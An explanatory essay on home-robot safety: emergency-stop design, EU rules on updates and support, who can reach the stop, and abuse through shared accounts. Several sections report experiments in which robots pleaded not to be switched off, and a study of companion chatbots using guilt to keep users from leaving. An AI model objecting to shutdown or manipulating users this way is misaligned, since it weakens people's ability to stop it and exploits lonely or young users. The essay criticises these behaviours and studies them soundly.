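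AI models make it even harder to separate security fixes from other changes. A model's behaviour depends on a very large number of values that the maker adjusts together in training. If the maker retrains a robot's model so that strangers can't trick it with spoken instructions, the new model may also fold laundry differently or approach people more closely. The owner can't accept the security fix without the other changes. The phrase "where technically feasible" would probably excuse the maker from separating them. The maker could still keep the robot's speed and distance limits in ordinary software outside the model, so that retraining can't change them.

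Separate updates don't help when the model runs on the maker's servers. The maker can replace the model there, and the robot may behave differently the next morning although its own software hasn't changed. The owner can't postpone the change or return to the earlier model. The maker could offer both models for a few months, but it would need server capacity for each. Telling owners the date of each change would be cheaper, and would help someone whose robot had started behaving oddly identify a possible cause.

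### Would the law catch an update that changes the stop?

For products that count as machinery, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires records that would make such changes easier to trace. From January 2027, new machines will have to do the following:

- Identify the installed software that they need to operate safely, and provide this information at any time in an easily accessible form.
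- Collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.
- Keep a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.

Machines that learn must also record data on the safety decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year.

An owner can use the first of these records directly, by noting the version number before and after an update. The five-year log is for national authorities, which may request it only to check that the machine conforms to the law. The Machinery Regulation gives someone injured by a robot no right to see the log, though a court might order the maker to produce it if that person claims compensation under a separate EU law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024. The duty to identify software covers only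 what is installed on the machine, not a remote model.

Records show that a stop has changed but don't prevent the change. The Regulation's main test for later changes is whether they are a "substantial modification", which under EU product law generally requires a new check of the product's conformity. Suppose owners of a home robot complain about pressing the stop button by accident, and the maker sends an update that makes the button work only after half a second. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot would then travel 1.44 metres before stopping instead of 1.04.

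| Condition for a substantial modification | Does the update meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it reaches the market or enters service | Yes |
| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change | Probably not, since the manufacturer designed the update |
| The change affects safety by creating a hazard or increasing a risk | Yes, because the robot travels further |
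| The machine now needs guards or protective devices that involve modifying its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | Probably not, since a lower speed limit might be enough |

The update must meet all four conditions to fall within the definition, so it would probably fall outside it. The definition works better for a factory that rebuilds a machine than for a maker that changes its own product. Arguably, "foresee" refers to what the maker had in mind at the time of sale. The Cyber Resilience Act supports that reading for its own definition, because a recital refers to changes the maker did not foresee in the "initial risk assessment". The Machinery Regulation has no such wording.

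Its ban on dangerous changes to safety settings has a similar gap. It names changes by the machine itself and by operators, but not by the manufacturer.

The requirements for the emergency stop are a better safeguard. Engaging the device must always trigger a stop command, and the device must stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. A half-second wait is hard to reconcile with either rule. If the robots count as machinery, the maker could not lawfully sell new ones with this software. The position is less clear for robots already in people's homes, because the Regulation mainly sets conditions for putting machines on the market. An authority that investigated could at least see from the log when the new safety software arrived.

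An engineer can prevent updates from changing the stop button by wiring it directly into the motor circuit. This is harder for a humanoid that has to crouch before it loses power, because software controls the crouch and the maker may need to improve it. Whenever an update affects the stop, the maker of such a robot should repeat the original stopping tests and publish the new stopping time and distance with the update.

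### How long does support last?

Buyers can't plan for the end of support unless they know when it will come. In autumn 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, looked up 184 connected products in 64 categories, including robot vacuums, televisions and baby monitors. They spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more on a Google search. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) reports that 163 of the pages (89 percent) did not disclose how long support would last. Staff found an answer through Google for 43 of those products, but found none for the other 120 or so, nearly two-thirds of the total.

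The stated support periods were not always reliable. Two product pages advertised "lifetime" support, but the makers' own support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one product and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

The FTC staff ignored manuals and other linked documents, so some makers may have disclosed more than the survey found. They also chose products largely from lists of recommended models, so results for cheap, obscure brands could be worse. Still, most shoppers would probably spend less time on the question than the staff's three minutes. The staff suggest that failing to disclose support periods could, depending on the facts, break US laws on warranties and on deceptive or unfair practices.

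Several states have considered requiring disclosure, partly on the basis of a model bill from Consumer Reports and other groups. California's SB 898, which goes furthest, would make makers guarantee at least five years of support, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 898 (Weber Pierson)* (2026). According to BillTrack50 (2026), makers could not shorten that period later and would have to notify owners six months before it ended and again on the day it ended. By August, the bill also required makers to offer a comparable replacement that could still receive updates, according to GovBuddy's *SB 898* (2026). The state Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but its outcome is unconfirmed.

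The New York and Massachusetts bills focus on disclosure. New York State Senate's *Connected consumer product end of life disclosure act* (2026) would require makers to disclose how long they will provide the support and security updates a product needs to function securely. Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate Docket, No. 3606* (2026) would put the guaranteed support period on the packaging and the maker's website. Consumer Reports (2026) supports the New York bill, arguing that makers would compete on how long their products last. It cites an estimate that lost software support and cloud connections have produced at least 130 million pounds (about 59,000 tonnes) of electronic waste since 2014.

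Disclosure should help people who compare products before buying. It would not have helped Echo owners, because Amazon removed an option while still supporting their speakers. Guaranteeing each important function for a set period would cover that case. A maker could promise on the box, for instance, that local speech processing will remain available until 2031.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to state the month and year in which support ends. Support must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. However, "support" in the Act means handling security flaws. The Act doesn't require makers to keep a remote model or other cloud service running, so a robot could lose most of its abilities after two years even if it receives security fixes for five.

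A maker that is closing must first warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. Embodied warned its customers but could not tell them exactly when the robots would stop working. No minimum period can bind a company that has run out of money. Families would be safer if the maker had to deposit working server software with an independent body before selling the first robot, to be released if the company closed. The Act includes a similar idea in a recital, but makers are only encouraged to consider releasing their source code when support ends.

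## Who can reach the stop, and do people use it?

A video that spread in March 2026 showed a humanoid robot dancing beside a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. Its hands slapped the table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away and two more had to help, but the robot kept marching while they held it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*. TechSpot says the first employee struggled with the robot while using a phone, apparently to find the controls in its app. The staff eventually deactivated the robot, which froze mid-move. Nobody was hurt.

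The restaurant told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and had come closer to the table at a guest's request, according to ThePrint. Ngo (2026) reported in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* that an employee said someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Both accounts may be true, but a stop is still necessary because people also need to stop a robot that is working properly in the wrong place. In June 2026 a humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public demonstration, and its engineers said that it was functioning "as intended" (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

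It is still unclear what stop control the Cupertino robot had. The American Bazaar cites TechCrunch as saying the robot looked like an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot. It may have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use.

### Stopping an AgiBot X2

If the robot was an X2, its emergency stop was on a handheld controller similar to a PlayStation 5 controller. According to AgiBot's user manual, the operator presses the L1, R1 and Create buttons together, which works in every mode. All the joints lose their force, and the 35-kilogram robot collapses.

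Pressing three buttons at once might technically count as the single action that ISO requires, but users are unlikely to guess the combination. It is also easy to get wrong. Pressing L1 and Create with the triangle button instead of R1 makes the robot wave its left arm.

To turn the robot off at its body, the user briefly presses a power button on the back of the battery, then holds it for five seconds. In Cupertino, someone would have had to hold that button while the robot danced and swung its arms. The company also forbids people to intervene by hand while the robot is moving, so a bystander without the controller has very few options under its manual.

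The way the dance ended suggests that the staff never found the emergency stop. Pressing it would have made an X2 go limp, but this robot froze. The staff may have ended the dance through the app instead.

Restarting an X2 could also surprise people. Someone with a hand near the robot's knees needs to know how it will move, but the manual is inconsistent. One passage says that L2 and X cancel the emergency stop and make the robot sit, and another says that the same buttons make it stand.

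### Six people in the house

A household can't train everyone who enters the way a restaurant can train its staff. The table shows how well four kinds of stop control would suit different people in a home with a robot.

| Person | Button on the robot | Spoken command | Phone app | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Works within reach | Fails in a noisy room | Slow if the phone is locked | Works if charged and close by |
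| Guest | Works if it is easy to recognise | May not know the wake word | Has no app or account | Doesn't know where it is |
| Child | May be too high or too stiff | Speech recognition may miss a frightened child | Usually has no access | May mistake it for a toy |
| Visiting carer | Needs a free hand | Works with both hands full | Works only if the owner has shared access | Works if it stays near the patient |
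| Disabled resident | May be out of reach from a bed, a wheelchair or the floor | Fails if speech is impaired | May suit someone who already controls a phone with accessibility tools | Can hang from the neck or a wheelchair |
| Partner without the account | Works unless it needs a code | Works unless it accepts only the owner's voice | The account holder can refuse access | Works unless the other partner keeps it |

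A red button on the robot suits the most people, because it needs no account, battery or instruction. But it doesn't work for disabled residents who can't reach or press it, and they may be the people the robot spends most of its time with. A home robot therefore also needs at least one stop that a person can wear or fix in place. This second stop could have a socket for the switches that some disabled people already operate with their head, foot or breath.

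Guests need to know that a stop exists. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026) reports that Satyress, a Californian company, explains on its website how to immobilise ThreeHalves, its four-legged rescue robot, by piercing the air reservoirs. The robot stands more than six feet tall and can carry a chainsaw, so few people would want to get close enough to do this. But the company is right to publish the information for everyone, not only for buyers. The maker of a home robot could inform guests better with a large picture on the robot's chest showing where the stop button is.

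Someone who can't reach a button may be able to stop a robot by voice, but that depends on details a guest can't see. The X2's manual describes a version that takes spoken commands only through a separate microphone supplied with the robot. Shouting "stop" from across the room would have no effect unless the person with the microphone was close by. AgiBot planned an update that would use the built-in microphone, but the speaker would then have to say a wake word first. The X2 also gives voice the lowest priority, behind the app and the controller, so input from the controller could override a spoken command. An emergency stop should have the highest priority wherever it comes from.

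Speech recognition also works less well for some of the people who need it most. Suppose it misses one shout in 20 from most adults, but eight in 20 from a resident with slurred speech after a stroke. If each attempt were independent, three shouts in a row would fail in about one emergency in 8,000 for most adults, and one in 16 for the resident. The resident's real failure rate would be higher, because whatever caused the first miss would probably cause the next. A maker that tests its voice stop only on its own engineers would miss this problem.

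### A remote control on the floor

A portable stop can be knocked out of the user's hand. In September 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences kicked the remote control out of an engineer's hand during a test in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). The report calls this an apparent malfunction and doesn't say whether the robot had another stop.

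A heartbeat might not help here, because a remote control lying on the floor can still send one. Industrial machines often have a grip switch that the operator must keep squeezing, so the machine stops if the operator drops it.

A grip switch would be a good idea for a person steering a robot by hand, including an owner making it dance for guests. It makes no sense for a robot that does the laundry alone, because somebody would have to hold the switch the whole time. For that robot, the second stop has to be somewhere the robot can't knock it away, such as on a wall or on the robot.

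### When one partner holds the account

Some people can't use the app because another person in the home won't let them. In *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), Nellie Bowles of The New York Times drew on more than 30 interviews with victims of domestic abuse, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, and the code for another woman's front door changed every day. Usually one partner had installed the devices and had all the passwords.

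These interviews show how such abuse works, but not how common it is. The abuser doesn't need to hack anything, because the product carries out the commands of its registered owner. Stronger passwords would only make the other partner's position worse.

An abusive account holder could do more with a robot than with a thermostat. 1X lets the owner of its NEO humanoid pilot it from anywhere, so an owner who had moved out could in principle keep watching the home and moving things in it. The partner who still lives there needs a stop that works without the account and that the account holder can't cancel remotely. The same control should turn off the cameras and microphones, as the button on Amazon's Astro does.

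Using the stop can be dangerous. Bowles reported a lawyer's warning that an abuser can see when a victim has disabled a device and may respond with more violence. If the owner is the abuser, a message such as "Your robot was stopped at 9:14 p.m." could put the victim at risk, though most makers would think it helpful. A maker can't know which households are violent, so a sensible default would be to show the stop on the robot and send no message.

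### Do people hesitate to switch a robot off?

Even people who can reach the switch may not use it. *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) tested this with the iCat, a 38-centimetre talking robot with a cat's face. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. The robot gave either clever or poor advice, and was either polite or pushy. The researchers had told participants that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When participants were told to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

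All 38 participants in the analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others.

| Robot | Participants | Average time until it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Clever and polite | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Poor advice but polite | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever but pushy | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor advice and pushy | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of this time was hesitation. The groups were tiny, times within them varied widely, and the researchers urge great care with the results. Every robot begged, so the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered.

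*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) directly tested how people respond when a robot begs to stay on. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A loudspeaker voice then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark.

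Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who switched it off waited 10.0 seconds on average after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one. People hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly pleaded with them. The researchers had expected a chatty, joking robot to be harder to switch off. They suggest that the businesslike robot's plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

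Not everyone who left the robot on felt sorry for it. Some said that they simply had the choice, and one was afraid of doing something wrong. In a later experiment, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024, *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*) therefore gave 106 students clear instructions to switch the robot off at the end. The students guided a Nao robot across a board or talked it through an imaginary route. The robot then said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33 percent) didn't switch it off at first, either because they refused or because they didn't know what to do. That share was close to the 30 percent in the earlier experiment, even though these students were disobeying an instruction.

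This supports the earlier result but isn't an exact replication, because every robot in the later experiment pleaded and there was no silent robot for comparison. Students who had supervised the robot were no more likely to switch it off than those who had worked with it as an equal, though they refused its request faster. People with a more positive attitude to robots were more likely to leave it on. If that holds outside the laboratory, the people who buy home robots may be among the most reluctant to switch them off.

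None of these robots was hurting anyone, so we can learn little about emergencies from the experiments. A parent whose child is under a robot's arm would probably not wait ten seconds because the robot objected. The cases in between are more worrying, such as a robot behaving a little strangely near a sleeping baby. If an objection added the same 5.3 seconds there, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel another 4.2 metres.

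Horstmann and colleagues also found that many people had trouble switching Nao off, which matters more for a stop button than the robot's pleading does. A single press on Nao's button produced a status report, and only a long press shut the robot down. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, only 36 managed it at the first attempt, eight needed between four and seven attempts, and eleven needed help. These were young, educated people in a quiet room, and the experimenter had shown them the button and explained how it worked about ten minutes earlier. This is good evidence that a long press is a poor way to stop a robot, as it is for a car.

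### Making the stop easier to press

Makers can remove several of these reasons to hesitate. The simplest step is to make sure that a robot never objects to being stopped. If a spoken warning would be useful, such as "I'm holding hot soup", the robot should stop moving first and give the warning afterwards. Otherwise the person would have to listen and decide, which ISO's standard tries to avoid.

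People should also be able to stop a product without losing anything they care about. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, Bartneck says people hesitate in particular if the robot would lose its memory or personality. A home robot can store both, and its maker should tell owners so plainly, because someone who has talked to it every evening for a year may not want to stop it if they think either could be lost.

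The way a robot moves as it shuts down may matter too. In *It was Tragic* (2025), participants switched off a robot arm. Most described the arm as dying when all its motors lost power at once, while most described it as going to sleep when it folded up gradually. A slow crouch would therefore suit a humanoid, and it is also less likely to injure someone than a fall. But an emergency stop may have to be abrupt, which could shock owners who have only ever seen the gentle version, so makers should show both in the set-up video.

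### Companions that don't want to end the conversation

Chatbots can also make leaving harder, as Nao did. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. More than a third of the apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

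Someone who has said goodbye would normally write almost nothing more, so even a few angry messages make that figure a large multiple. The user can also close the app at any moment without reading the reply. The problem is more serious for people who are lonely or very young, and for companions without a screen. If a talking toy answers a child's goodnight with a question, the child has no app to close, and the conversation continues until the child stops answering or an adult finds the switch.

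An easy remedy would be for the product to treat a goodbye as a command, give one neutral reply and end the session. A physical switch should still end the conversation when the software doesn't recognise the goodbye. China's planned standard for humanoids would similarly require one control that turns off the robot's "emotional mode". Companies have a commercial reason to resist, because longer conversations improve their usage statistics.

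### The case against a stop for everyone

Letting anyone stop a robot also lets people stop it when they shouldn't. Children and some adults will press the button for fun, and a burglar could use it to disable a robot that patrols the house. The most serious objection is that stopping a care robot could injure someone. If a visitor presses the button while the robot is helping a person out of a chair, the person could fall.

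Pranks are the easiest objection to an unlocked stop to answer. If guests stop a robot five times in an evening and each restart takes two minutes, the household loses ten minutes. If the stop is locked, someone could break a wrist because they can't stop the robot in time. A household that doesn't want to put up with pranks can switch the robot off before guests arrive.

Restarting can be harder than stopping. Anyone behind the four-legged RBQ robot can stop it by pressing its red button, but a passer-by probably couldn't restart it. Rainbow Robotics tells users to move people and animals at least 2 metres away and then restart the robot through the company's software or controller.

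Restricting who can restart a robot creates two problems in a home. An abusive partner with the account could be the only person able to restart it, and could do so from another city. Restarting should therefore require someone next to the robot as well as a code. Also, if a visiting child stopped the robot as a prank, a disabled resident who depends on it could be stranded until a carer arrived. That resident needs a code too, and a way to enter it that suits their disability.

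Burglary is a weaker objection to a stop button than it seems, because a burglar who can reach the button can also throw a blanket over the robot or shut it in a cupboard. The stop only has to end movement, so the cameras can keep recording and the robot can send an alert. But both the camera and the alert are dangerous for an abused partner. One possible compromise is to send alerts only in a mode meant for an empty house, such as Astro's Away mode, and to let someone at home end that mode on the robot itself. An abuser could still switch the mode on remotely, so a light on the robot should show when the mode is active.

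An open stop should work only for people near the robot. If anyone on the internet could send the command, one attacker could halt every robot of a model at once, including those helping people to stand. Being in the room is a better test of who should be allowed to stop a robot than having an account, because the people in the room can see what it is doing and are the ones it can hurt.

The care robot's stop should remain unlocked but work differently. If someone presses the button while the robot is supporting a person's weight, it should hold still, using brakes that work without power, and then slowly lower the person back into the chair. Someone must be able to interrupt the lowering if a hand or foot is in the way. The person being lifted also needs a button, since they will feel pain before a visitor notices a problem. A maker that can't provide a safe stop halfway through a lift has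 a reason to leave lifting out of the product, because a fault in the robot could interrupt the lift at the same point as a visitor could.
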